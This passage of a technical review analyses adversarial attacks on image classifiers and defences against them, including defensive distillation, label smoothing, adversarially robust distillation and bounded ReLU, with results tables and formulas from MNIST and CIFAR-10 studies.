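The attack also depends on the weight c. If c is too small, the search stays close to the original image and never reaches the target class. If it is too large, the search succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find the smallest c that worked, running 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each in their tests. The L2 attack also starts from several random points near the image, in case one search gets stuck.

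The L0 and L-infinity norms do not suit gradient descent, so attacks using them need extra steps. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, permanently restores it to its original value, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. The JSMA does the opposite, starting with no altered pixels and adding them. The L-infinity attack penalises every change above a limit and lowers the limit by a tenth each time it succeeds. Penalising only the largest change would make the search oscillate between two pixels as each in turn became the most changed.

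### How much robustness was left

All the earlier attacks that Carlini and Wagner tried failed on networks distilled at T = 100. Their own attacks reached the target class every time, on both datasets and in all three norms. Each cell below gives the mean distortion without distillation and then with it:

| Norm and dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 8.5 → 10 | 16 → 19 | 33 → 36 |
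| L0, CIFAR-10 | 5.9 → 7.4 | 13 → 15 | 24 → 29 |
| L2, MNIST | 1.36 → 1.7 | 1.76 → 2.2 | 2.60 → 2.9 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.92 |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.25 |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 → 0.002 | 0.013 → 0.023 | 0.019 → 0.038 |

The value of 0.002 is almost certainly a misprint. The attack rounds pixels to 256 levels, so the smallest possible change is about 0.004, and roughly 80% of the images need some change. The L2 figures for undistilled MNIST networks are lower than the 1.94 and 6.03 given earlier because the earlier figures came from the comparison of candidate functions, not from the finished attack.

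These results refute the claim that distillation made networks much more robust. Papernot and colleagues had estimated that reaching the easiest target class on MNIST required changing about 12 pixels without distillation and 108 with it. On the distilled network in the table, it took 10, and that upper bound holds even if other attacks fail. The near-zero success rates of 2015 were therefore not evidence that adversarial examples had become rare or farther from the original images.

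The same results are consistent with a smaller gain. Apart from the apparent misprint, every figure is higher with distillation. The increase is 8% to 25% on MNIST, while the L2 and L-infinity distortions roughly double on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value, which fits the MNIST results better than the CIFAR-10 ones. In absolute terms, the CIFAR-10 network was still very fragile. An L2 change of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, alters each by about 0.011, or less than three of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness.

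The CIFAR-10 difference has several possible causes. The boundaries may have moved outwards, or the attack may have come less close to the minimum on the distilled network. Two training runs can also differ by chance, and the table reports no variation between runs. Because both measured distances are upper bounds, the true ratio of the minimums could be larger or smaller than the measured ratio. The relative gain could be larger than measured if the attack overshot much further on the undistilled network, though nothing in the results suggests that it did.

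Carlini and Wagner tested distillation temperatures from 1 to 100 on MNIST to see whether higher temperatures increased the distortion needed for a successful attack. As the temperature rose, the success rate of their JSMA implementation fell rapidly, as in the original study. But the mean L2 distortion found by their own attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Higher temperatures had made JSMA fail more often without moving adversarial examples further from the original inputs. Carlini and Wagner reported this test only for MNIST, so it doesn't explain the larger difference on CIFAR-10.

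### Attacks that bypass the distilled network's gradients

As an independent check, Carlini and Wagner ran a transfer attack from an undistilled MNIST network to a distilled one. An example that barely crosses the first network's boundary may not cross the second's, so they raised κ, the minimum amount by which the target's logit must exceed every other logit on the first network.

The first transfer test used two undistilled networks, each trained on half of the training images. The transfer rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. This could be because the distilled network's boundaries lay somewhat further out, or only because they differed more from those of the first network.

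An attacker can also build the first network from scratch. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do so with nothing but the labels that the target network assigns. Several of them had also proposed defensive distillation. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, and ask the target network to label them.
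2. Train a new network, the substitute, on those labels.
3. Compute the substitute's gradient at each image for the assigned label, and shift every pixel by a fixed amount according to its sign. This produces new images in directions where the outputs change quickly.
4. Have the target label the new images, add them to the set, and train the substitute again. Each round doubles the set.
5. After several rounds, run FGSM on the substitute and give the resulting images to the target.

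The substitute doesn't have to be very accurate. It only needs boundaries close enough to the target's for adversarial examples to transfer.

Papernot and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST networks distilled at T = 5, 10 and 100. The attack failed when run directly on them but succeeded through an undistilled substitute at all three temperatures. They published the success rates only as curves. They suggested that distillation reduces the gradients near the training points, while the substitute still has the gradients that FGSM needs.

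The scaling argument leads to the same prediction. Scaling changes no labels, so an attacker would collect the same training data and could build the same substitute. By 2017, Papernot and McDaniel themselves attributed the original defence's success against FGSM and the JSMA to gradient masking.

The substitute attack is more useful for showing that the defence fails than for measuring how close adversarial examples are to the original inputs, because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount and often needs a larger change than a careful search would. The L-infinity figures in the table give tighter bounds on that distance.

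### Whether simpler attacks would have been enough

Katzir and Elovici argued that an attacker needed neither a new optimisation method nor a substitute. It was enough to aim at a particular wrong class. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class i is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = P_i - y_i$$

where P_i is the network's probability for class i, and y_i is 1 for the class named in the loss and 0 for all others. The usual FGSM names the correct class and tries to raise the loss. On a saturated network, the correct class has P = 1 and y = 1, and every other class has P = 0 and y = 0, so all the derivatives are zero.

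A targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. The derivative of the loss is 0 − 1 = −1 for the target's logit and 1 − 0 = 1 for the correct class's logit, so the gradient does not vanish. Lowering the loss raises the target's logit and lowers the correct one's, which is close to what the logit-based attack does.

Katzir and Elovici's experiment used two MNIST digits and a network distilled at T = 30. Ordinary FGSM left most images correctly classified, while the targeted version changed the answers. Targeted attacks with many small steps also worked. They showed this with plots of the logits and gave no success rates, so the experimental evidence is weaker than the derivation. They credited Ross and Doshi-Velez with noticing the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks earlier.

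The JSMA failed even though it is targeted. Katzir and Elovici attribute this to the part of the attack that tries to lower the correct class's output. Judging from the formulas, a simpler reason may be that the JSMA differentiates the target's probability directly, which leaves a tiny factor from the softmax in the gradient. Attacks that use the loss differentiate the logarithm of that probability, which divides by the probability and cancels the factor.

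The same point may resolve a conflict between the two accounts. Carlini and Wagner reported that the attack of Szegedy and colleagues failed on distilled networks because its gradient was zero, although it too minimises a targeted loss. The cancellation can't take place if a program first computes the target's probability and rounds it to zero, but the gradient survives if the program computes the softmax and the logarithm together. This is a conjecture, but if it is correct, two implementations of the same attack could give opposite results, and the apparent strength of the defence depended on a detail of the attacker's software.

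Carlini and Wagner wrote that FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T, and that they could not explain why. They cited the July 2016 note by Papernot and McDaniel, which doesn't mention this division. FGSM is also a weak test when it has to reach a chosen class. On undistilled MNIST networks, it succeeded for 42% of random targets and none of the hardest ones, so its failure on a distilled network reveals little about that network.

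Katzir and Elovici argued from their derivation, much more broadly, that a network that blocked targeted attacks could no longer learn, because these attacks use the same error signal as training. This holds only for defences that remove the gradient. A network whose decision boundaries lie further from the images can keep all its gradients and still require a larger change to the image.

They also ran a comparison missing from the original study, in which they trained a single network at a high temperature on ordinary labels, with no teacher, and then set the temperature to 1. They reported that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 this method did about as well as full defensive distillation in both accuracy and resistance to attack. The high training temperature was enough to produce the effect, and the soft labels, which supplied the main theoretical argument for the defence, had apparently contributed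 little.

The same pattern has appeared in recent work. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 at various temperatures and attacked them at T = 1, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. One attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps from a random starting point near the image. The other was a Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

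| Training temperature | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

On the network trained at a temperature of 100, PGD lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the network on more than half of the images within the same limit. PGD must therefore have missed most of the adversarial examples. Xuan and colleagues interpreted the PGD results as a real gain in robustness, reasoning that attacking at T = 1 leaves the gradients at full strength. But at T = 1, the enlarged logits saturate the softmax.

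The rise in accuracy from 19% to 37% under the Carlini-Wagner attack is weak evidence of a smaller gain in robustness. At a training temperature of 1, the attack left 19% of the images correctly classified, while PGD left none, so it was missing adversarial examples even on the ordinary network.

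## Later versions of distillation as a defence

In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel revised their defence to try to fix its vulnerability to transfer attacks and its gradient masking. The revised version keeps both networks at T = 1 throughout instead of using a high temperature, and it gives the second network a different kind of label.

### Labels that record uncertainty

The soft labels of 2015 recorded which classes an image resembled. The new labels record how unsure the first network is about an image, which Papernot and McDaniel measure with dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons, normally only during training. They leave it on afterwards and run each image through the first network N times, so that every run uses a slightly different network and produces slightly different logits. If $z_j^m$ is the logit of class j in run m, and $\bar z_j$ is its mean over all runs,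 the uncertainty is the total variance

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\sum_{j}\big(z_j^m(x)-\bar z_j(x)\big)^2$$

The second network has one extra output, an outlier class for suspicious inputs. An image whose correct class is l gets the label

$$k_l = 1-\alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

and zero for every other class. Here σ_max is the largest uncertainty of any image, and α sets how much weight uncertainty receives. At α = 0.9, the value Papernot and McDaniel used, an image with a fifth of the maximum uncertainty gets 0.82 for its correct class and 0.18 for the outlier class. The most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9, which teaches the second network to reject it.

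Papernot and McDaniel wanted the second network to be uncertain about inputs far from its training data, so that it would reject adversarial examples it could not classify correctly. But its training labels cover only unaltered images, so it has to generalise from these to altered ones. The labels also no longer contain the similarities between classes that had justified distillation in 2015.

A further term in the training loss deals with very small changes to the input. It uses the same kind of logit difference as the Carlini-Wagner attack:

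$$-\gamma\,\max\Big(\max_{j\neq l,\,\text{outlier}} z_j(x)-z_l(x),\;\kappa\Big)$$

with κ = 40. As printed, this term has no effect on an image that the network classifies correctly, because the difference is then negative and the outer maximum is always 40. The signs are probably a slip, and the intended term would reward the correct class for leading the other digits by up to 40. A lead that large would saturate the softmax again, although the term's weight of 0.0005 makes its actual effect hard to judge.

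### How the revised defence was tested

Papernot and McDaniel tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, with 20 dropout runs per image. Accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and the network rejected fewer than 1% of unaltered digits. A fast gradient attack fooled the undefended network on 90.8% of images, the JSMA on 92.2% and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on 96.0%.

"Extending Defensive Distillation" reports the defended network's results only as curves. It counts an attack as defeated if the network gave the original class or chose the outlier class. By that count, the network defeated a large fraction of the fast gradient and JSMA examples with an L2 change below 4. Changes above 5 began to alter the digit itself.

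The Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded when its margin κ, the minimum lead it requires for the target class, was between 2 and 2.5. Its failures at smaller margins are odd, because an image on which the target class leads by 2 also satisfies any smaller margin. The failures suggest that the search stopped too early, or that clipping the finished image pushed it back across the boundary. Either way, an attacker can choose κ, so the defence is only as strong as it is against margins in that range.

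The transfer test was more informative, and the 2015 study had not included one. Papernot and McDaniel made adversarial examples on other networks with the same architecture and training data, some undefended and some with the new defence. If the defended network had merely hidden its gradients, these examples should have fooled it much more often than direct attacks did. The rates were similar, which is evidence against gradient masking but not proof. Direct and transferred attacks can both miss the nearest adversarial example, and Papernot and McDaniel noted that Carlini-Wagner examples transferred less well at a margin of about 2.

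The JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack each aimed at a randomly chosen digit and never at the outlier class, which is of no use to an attacker. The fast gradient attack did not avoid the outlier class. It raises the loss for the correct class in the steepest direction, which in this network may lead towards the outlier class, where the attack counts as defeated. An adaptive version would aim for a wrong digit while keeping the outlier score low. The paper describes its evaluation as preliminary, and it covered only MNIST.

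### Label smoothing, the cheap relative

Label smoothing produces soft labels without a teacher by moving a fixed share of the probability from the correct class to the others. In 2015 Papernot and colleagues tried it on MNIST, assigning 0.9 to the correct digit and 0.01 to each of the others. The JSMA succeeded in 86.00% of attempts, compared with 95.89% with no defence and under 1% with distillation. They attributed distillation's advantage over label smoothing to the similarities between classes that a teacher's probabilities capture.

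The size of the logits explains it better. The loss on a smoothed label is lowest when the network's probabilities match the label, which happens when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.5. Any larger lead increases the loss. At a lead of 4.5, the correct class has a probability of about 0.91 and the softmax factor p(1 − p) is 0.08, so the JSMA still has a usable gradient. Training at a high temperature makes the differences between logits so large that this factor rounds to zero. The gap between 86% and 1% can therefore arise without any difference in minimum distortion.

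Warde-Farley and Goodfellow independently tested label smoothing and found that it partly resisted FGSM. Papernot and colleagues suggested that smoothing might be enough against a single-step attack that needs little computation, but not against an iterative one. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) makes the same distinction.

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) compared bounded ReLU with earlier defences. They tested label smoothing instead of defensive distillation, as a substitute that needs less computation. On MNIST, they increased the FGSM step size until the network's answer changed. Accuracy was 37.06% with smoothing and 52.07% without any defence. The average change needed, relative to the size of the image, was also smaller with smoothing (0.152 against 0.202).

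Masking could not have produced this result, since it makes a network look stronger and not weaker. Smoothing also did worse against examples that Zantedeschi and colleagues transferred from another network:

| Transferred attack on MNIST | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.46% | 86.79% |
| Random step, then FGSM | 40.70% | 20.28% |
| DeepFool | 92.95% | 84.58% |
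| JSMA | 97.95% | 95.86% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.10% | 84.81% |

On CIFAR-10 the losses were small, between 0.5 and 2.1 percentage points.

These findings do not contradict one another, because each concerns a particular attack on a particular network. But two of them involve FGSM and still point in opposite directions. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, offer a formula that shows how this can happen. If the network is roughly linear near an image, the smallest L-infinity change that turns class y into class w is about

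$$\epsilon \approx \frac{z_y - z_w}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_w\|_1}$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead, and the denominator is how fast an attacker can reduce it. Smoothing shrinks the lead by design, so it helps only if the denominator shrinks by a larger factor. In an MNIST network that Shafahi and colleagues examined, the denominator shrank by a slightly smaller factor, and robustness fell a little. A different architecture or amount of smoothing could increase robustness instead.

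The formula is only approximate. For an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, it predicted that 56.73% of images would survive FGSM, but about 95% did. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) reached the opposite conclusion about smoothing in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*. They reported that it generally improved robustness to FGSM, its iterated form, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

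Shafahi and colleagues obtained much larger gains by combining smoothing with Gaussian noise on the training images. The noise sharply reduced the denominator. On CIFAR-10, noise combined with either smoothing or a direct penalty on large logits gave about 50% accuracy under iterative attacks, compared with about 47% for a network trained on adversarial examples. The evaluation included attacks based on the ordinary loss and on the logits, as well as transfer attacks, but no attacks designed for this defence.

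Label smoothing was a poor substitute for defensive distillation. Zantedeschi and colleagues found that it raised the average size of the loss gradient from 0.0609 to 0.2289, whereas distillation had reduced most gradients almost to zero. Their figure of 37.06% for label smoothing therefore does not show how a distilled network would have done.

### Learning from a robust teacher

The teachers in defensive distillation had no robustness to pass on. Adversarial training can produce a robust teacher. At each training step, an attack alters the images, and the network learns to classify them correctly despite the changes. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) asked whether a small student can inherit such a teacher's robustness.

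Their experiments on CIFAR-10 separate the effect of the teacher from that of the training images. Every student in the table is a MobileNetV2, a small network meant for devices with little computing power. The attack is 20-step PGD, which changes each pixel by at most 8/255.

| Teacher | Student's training images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 93.53% | 0.0% |
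| Robust | Unaltered | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| None | Adversarial | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Robust | Adversarial | 79.47% | 50.22% |

The student of the ordinary teacher learned from soft labels at a temperature of 30 and had no robustness. Goldblum and colleagues present this as confirmation that defensive distillation fails, but defensive distillation also trains the teacher at a high temperature. They describe their teacher as naturally trained, which suggests a temperature of 1, and a student that matches such a teacher at T = 30 copies logits of ordinary size. Without the inflated logits that can make a distilled network appear robust, PGD had usable gradients, unlike in the high-temperature experiments of Xuan and colleagues.

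With a robust teacher, the student reached 38.21%, most of the teacher's 44.46%, although it was trained without adversarial examples. Goldblum and colleagues suspected that a robust teacher's probabilities are more accurate for altered images too. A plausible mechanism is that a robust teacher's outputs change slowly as the image changes, and a student that matches them on enough images partly inherits this property.

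Their further tests fit this account. Without random crops and mirror images, which add more points to match, robustness fell from 38.21% to 32.05%. Giving ordinary labels 5% of the weight in the loss reduced robustness to 9.65%. Temperature had little effect (35.44% at T = 1 and 38.65% at T = 100), whereas in defensive distillation it had produced nearly all the apparent gain.

Students trained on unaltered images don't reliably inherit their teacher's robustness, though. A larger teacher with 56.61% accuracy under PGD produced a student with 21.69%, and another with 45.75% produced one with 5.46%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a teacher with 28.36% produced a student with 1.30%. A student can evidently match its teacher on the training images and still behave quite differently between them.

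Adversarially robust distillation (ARD) removes some of that freedom. With F for the teacher, F^d for the student and T for the temperature of both, it solves

$$\min_{F^d}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(F^d(x+\delta),\,F(x)\big)\Big], \qquad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\, \ell\big(F^d(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Each training step first runs PGD against the current student to find the change δ, within the limit ε, that most increases its loss ℓ. It then trains the student to match, on the altered image, the teacher's output on the original. The factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. This objective aims directly at a larger minimum distortion because it trains the student to give the same output everywhere within ε of the training image, whereas softening labels changes only the target output at the image itself.

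The table shows that most of the student's robustness came from training on adversarial images. A student trained on them with an ordinary teacher reached 44.61%. Using a robust teacher added 5.6 percentage points, which put the student 3.3 points above a network trained adversarially without a teacher.

Goldblum and colleagues also tried PGD with 1,000 steps, PGD with 100 random restarts, DeepFool and a form of FGSM with momentum, none of which was designed specifically for ARD. Against 1,000-step PGD, a student of another robust teacher was 49.98% accurate, compared with 46.51% for adversarial training alone. The student had scored 50.42% against 20 steps, so the extra steps lowered its accuracy by only 0.44 percentage points.

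### Why a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

Later work has used harder tests and found that the choice of teacher can cancel the benefit. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) compares six distillation methods across many robust teachers. It measures each student's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one needing no gradients. The baseline, a form of adversarial training without a teacher called TRADES, reached 46.46%. Some teachers' students averaged more than three percentage points below that.

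Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to teachers that are too confident about images the student cannot learn. They trained 60 networks of each of several architectures, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and looked for training images that all 60 got wrong. For ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images met this test. For a much larger network only 1,559 did, so whether a student can learn an image depends partly on the student's capacity.

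Suppose the student can't represent the only feature that would classify an image robustly. If the teacher is confident about the image, its label acts like an ordinary label and keeps pushing the student towards the correct class. The student can fit that label only by memorising noise peculiar to the image, which an attacker can exploit. If the teacher is unsure, its label doesn't keep pushing the student in this way.

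Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network. The student's error under attack tends to zero with the unsure teacher but stays near one half or higher with the confident one. The proof assumes that the student cannot detect the feature at all, so the evidence for deep networks comes from experiments. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones, students of a confident teacher became steadily less robust, while students of an unsure teacher largely kept their robustness.

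They then compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images by its entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and 2.30 for equal probabilities over ten classes:

| Teacher's entropy | Accuracy, no attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33% | 42.46% | 40.68% |
| 1.882 | 85.10% | 54.97% | 50.59% |

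The figures are averages over the five methods. The low-confidence teacher came from low-temperature distillation, which *LTD* (2021) presents as a form of adversarial training that avoids gradient masking. Its success gives some support to the original idea that soft labels can prevent harmful overconfidence, but only for students that also train on adversarial examples.

Neither PGD nor AutoAttack is an adaptive attack designed for these students. But AutoAttack lowered the averages by only 1.8 and 4.4 points from their PGD values, so PGD had missed far fewer adversarial examples than it did on the networks of Xuan and colleagues.

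## Bounded ReLU: the method, the reported gains and the attacks that followed

Bounded ReLU (BReLU) changes the network itself instead of its training labels. An ordinary ReLU passes on any positive input, however large, while a bounded one stops at a cut-off t:

$$f_t(x) = \min(\max(x,\,0),\,t)$$

The function returns 0 for a negative input, t for an input above t, and the input itself in between.

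Liew, Khalil-Hani and Bakhteri proposed bounded ReLU in 2016 to make training more stable. A year later, Zantedeschi and colleagues adopted it as a defence and combined it with training on noisy copies of the images. Most of their experiments tested the two together, so it is hard to tell how much bounded ReLU contributed.

They advised choosing t to suit the range of the inputs. If t is too low, useful signals can't get through and the network performs worse. If it is too high, the function acts like an ordinary ReLU. They used t = 1 for pixels that ranged from 0 to 1.

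### The argument from accumulated errors

Each layer of a network works on the outputs of the previous layer, so a small change to the image can grow from layer to layer. If every layer enlarged it tenfold, a change of 0.01 in the pixels would become a change of 10 after three layers, and the softmax could turn that into a confident wrong answer. Zantedeschi and colleagues considered this accumulation the main cause of adversarial examples. Bounded ReLU limits it by capping each neuron's output. With a cap of 1, no neuron's output can change by more than 1.

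The cap therefore rules out large changes to single neurons, but an attack can succeed without them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect, and the same applies to neurons inside the network. Suppose 100 neurons feed a logit through weights of size 0.5, and each shifts by 0.05 in the harmful direction. The logit moves by 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5, enough to overturn a lead of 2, and every neuron can stay well below the cap.

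Zantedeschi and colleagues also offered a mathematical argument. For a ReLU network F, an input x and a change Δx, they start from the bound

$$\|F(x) - F(x+\Delta x)\| \le M\,\|\Delta x\|$$

Here M is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate at which its output can change with its input, and it depends on the weights, so training can make M very large. For a network with bounded ReLU they give

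$$\|F(x) - F(x+\Delta x)\| \le t\,\|\mathbf{1}\|$$

where **1** is a list of ones, one for each output. The reason is simple: if every output lies between 0 and t, none can change by more than t. They concluded that the cap makes the network more stable, because this bound is tighter when t is small and doesn't depend on the weights.

The new bound also doesn't depend on Δx, and this defeats its purpose. It allows the same change in output for a tiny change to the image as for a huge one, whereas robustness means that tiny changes have little effect. Take the function

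$$f(x) = \min(\max(1000x,\,0),\,1)$$

The function f is a single neuron with a weight of 1,000 and a cap of 1. It satisfies the bound, since its output never changes by more than 1. Yet its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.001. If a classifier answers "cat" when f(x) is below 0.5 and "truck" otherwise, raising x from 0 to 0.0005 changes its answer from "cat" to "truck". The answer would switch at the same point without the cap, because the cap only takes effect from x = 0.001.

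Here M is 1,000, so the new bound is tighter than the older ReLU bound only for changes above 0.001. For a change of 0.0001, the ReLU bound lets the output move by at most 0.1, while the new bound allows a move of 1.

Another problem is that the paper defines F to include the softmax, whose outputs are probabilities and so lie between 0 and 1 in any classifier. With t = 1, an undefended ReLU network therefore satisfies the new bound too. The bound would be specific to capped networks if it applied to the last hidden layer. But the logits are weighted sums of that layer's outputs, so any limit on how far they can move would again depend on the learned weights.

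### What happens to the gradient at the cap

Bounded ReLU can also interfere with attacks. Its slope is 1 between its two limits and 0 everywhere else, according to the survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024). A network's gradient for one pixel is the sum of contributions from every path between that pixel and the output, and each contribution is the product of the weights and slopes along the path. A neuron with a slope of 0 therefore removes the contribution of every path through it. In ordinary ReLU, neurons with negative input have a slope of 0. In bounded ReLU, neurons with input above the cap do too. If every neuron in some layer is at one limit or the other, the gradient is zero.

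In the example above, f(x) = 1 and the gradient is 0 at x = 0.002, so FGSM would return the input unchanged, even though lowering x by slightly more than 0.0015 would change the answer. At x = 5, the output is still 1 and the gradient is still 0, but an attacker would have to lower x by almost 5. The gradient can therefore be zero at both fragile and very robust inputs. Saturation could make a network more robust, because small changes to a saturated neuron's input don't change its output, but the gradient doesn't show how far that input is above the cap.

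### Training on noisy images

The other half of the defence is Gaussian data augmentation (GDA). It adds copies of the training images with random normal noise on every pixel and keeps the original labels. In full, the network's weights θ should minimise the loss J averaged over the images x, their labels y and the noise r:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,J(\theta,\, x+r,\, y)\,\big], \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 I)$$

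Zantedeschi and colleagues approximated this with ten noisy copies of each image. The noise had a standard deviation σ of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10.

They presented GDA as an alternative to adversarial training, which usually adds one altered copy of each image and so protects it in only one direction. Random noise covers many directions and takes almost no computation to generate. They preferred Gaussian noise to uniform noise because it produces small shifts most often, which should teach the network to lose confidence gradually as it moves away from an image. On two artificial datasets with two classes each (concentric circles and interlocking half-moons), the network's confidence fell more smoothly with GDA than with the alternatives they tested.

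Training with random noise could give some protection against adversarial changes, even though such noise rarely fools a classifier. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance d from an image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ pushes a copy of the image across it with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds d/σ, which is 16% when d equals σ, 2.3% at 2σ and 0.1% at 3σ. A boundary closer than about 3σ therefore causes errors on the noisy copies, and training will tend to push it outwards. Beyond that distance, this effect largely disappears. For the values of σ used here, 3σ is 0.9 on MNIST and 0.15 on CIFAR-10 in the L2 norm. These figures are only a rough guide because boundaries in real networks curve, but they give a reason to expect a real, limited gain.

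### The reported gains

Only one set of experiments tested the cap on its own. Zantedeschi and colleagues built a convolutional network with three convolutional layers and a softmax. They also built a ResNet, a network with a shortcut that carries the output of an early layer past the layers that follow. They trained each with ordinary and with bounded ReLU on MNIST, made FGSM examples with ε = 0.1 on all four networks, and tried every set on every network. The table gives the accuracy that remained, and the direct attacks are the cases where the same network appears in the row and the column:

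| Examples made on | Tested on CNN | CNN, capped | ResNet | ResNet, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 73.88% | 90.16% | 89.49% | 88.26% |
| CNN, capped | 94.00% | 87.74% | 90.73% | 90.02% |
| ResNet | 94.46% | 93.65% | 61.88% | 75.94% |
| ResNet, capped | 94.21% | 93.91% | 78.70% | 58.51% |

Under direct attack, the cap raised the accuracy of the plain convolutional network (CNN) from 73.88% to 87.74% but lowered the ResNet's from 61.88% to 58.51%.

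These results were meant to decide between two explanations of adversarial examples. The first is that errors accumulate. The second is that adversarial changes switch off the neurons that should respond, in which case a shortcut should help a network and a cap should hurt it. Zantedeschi and colleagues rejected the second explanation because the ResNet did no better than the CNN and the cap helped the CNN. But the cap hurt the ResNet, as the second explanation predicts. They ran their remaining experiments on the CNN alone.

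The table shows little sign of severe gradient masking, because attacking the capped CNN directly reduced its accuracy more (to 87.74%) than using examples made on the uncapped CNN did (to 90.16%). This is a weak check, since FGSM examples of this size transferred poorly between most of these networks. The paper also gives only one figure for each pair and does not report variation between training runs.

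Other experiments compared noise alone with noise and cap together, but left out the cap by itself. In one, FGSM increased its step size until the network's answer changed:

| Network (MNIST) | Accuracy | Relative size of change | Distance to training images | Loss sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52.07% | 0.202 | 3.90 | 0.0609 |
| Noise | 73.96% | 0.440 | 10.36 | 0.0244 |
| Noise and cap | 69.56% | 0.471 | 9.31 | 0.0753 |

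Of these measures, the relative size of the change is the closest to the minimum distortion. It is the L2 norm of the change divided by that of the image, averaged over the images. Noise alone more than doubled this average. Adding the cap increased it by a further 7%, but reduced accuracy under attack by 4.4 points. The cap also reduced the average distance from each adversarial image to its nearest training image. Zantedeschi and colleagues had proposed that distance as a sign of how easily a defender could detect an attack.

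The accuracy column shows that the attack was weak. An attack that can enlarge its step until the classification changes should leave almost no image correctly classified. This one left 52.07% correctly classified on the undefended network, although the Carlini-Wagner attack had succeeded on every image with other undefended MNIST networks. FGSM computes one direction for each image and varies only the length of the step, so it fails if no wrong class lies along that line. Zantedeschi and colleagues don't explain how they counted such failures in the averages. Higher accuracy in this test could mean either that the decision boundaries had moved farther from the images or that more of the boundaries lay off the attack's line.

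Loss sensitivity, in the last column, is the average L2 norm of the gradient of the loss at the test images. Zantedeschi and colleagues meant it as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, with a lower value indicating a smoother network. But a Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, and an average over the test images can miss steep places between them. By this measure, the smoothing came from the noise, which cut the value by 60%. Adding the cap then tripled it, to 24% above the undefended network, whereas the stability argument predicted a decrease. The increase also makes it unlikely that the cap had shrunk the gradients at most images, as distillation had done, although a few large gradients can raise the average even when many others are zero.

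In the transfer tests, all the examples came from an undefended ResNet. The figures below are again accuracies:

| Transferred attack | MNIST, noise | MNIST, noise and cap | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, noise and cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.47% | 98.08% | 51.55% | 59.96% | 55.65% |
| Random step, then FGSM | 80.25% | 75.50% | 57.22% | 71.93% | 69.43% |
| DeepFool | 97.84% | 98.00% | 77.76% | 76.80% | 74.97% |
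| JSMA | 98.96% | 98.88% | 76.85% | 76.45% | 74.73% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.87% | 98.03% | 77.79% | 76.61% | 74.78% |

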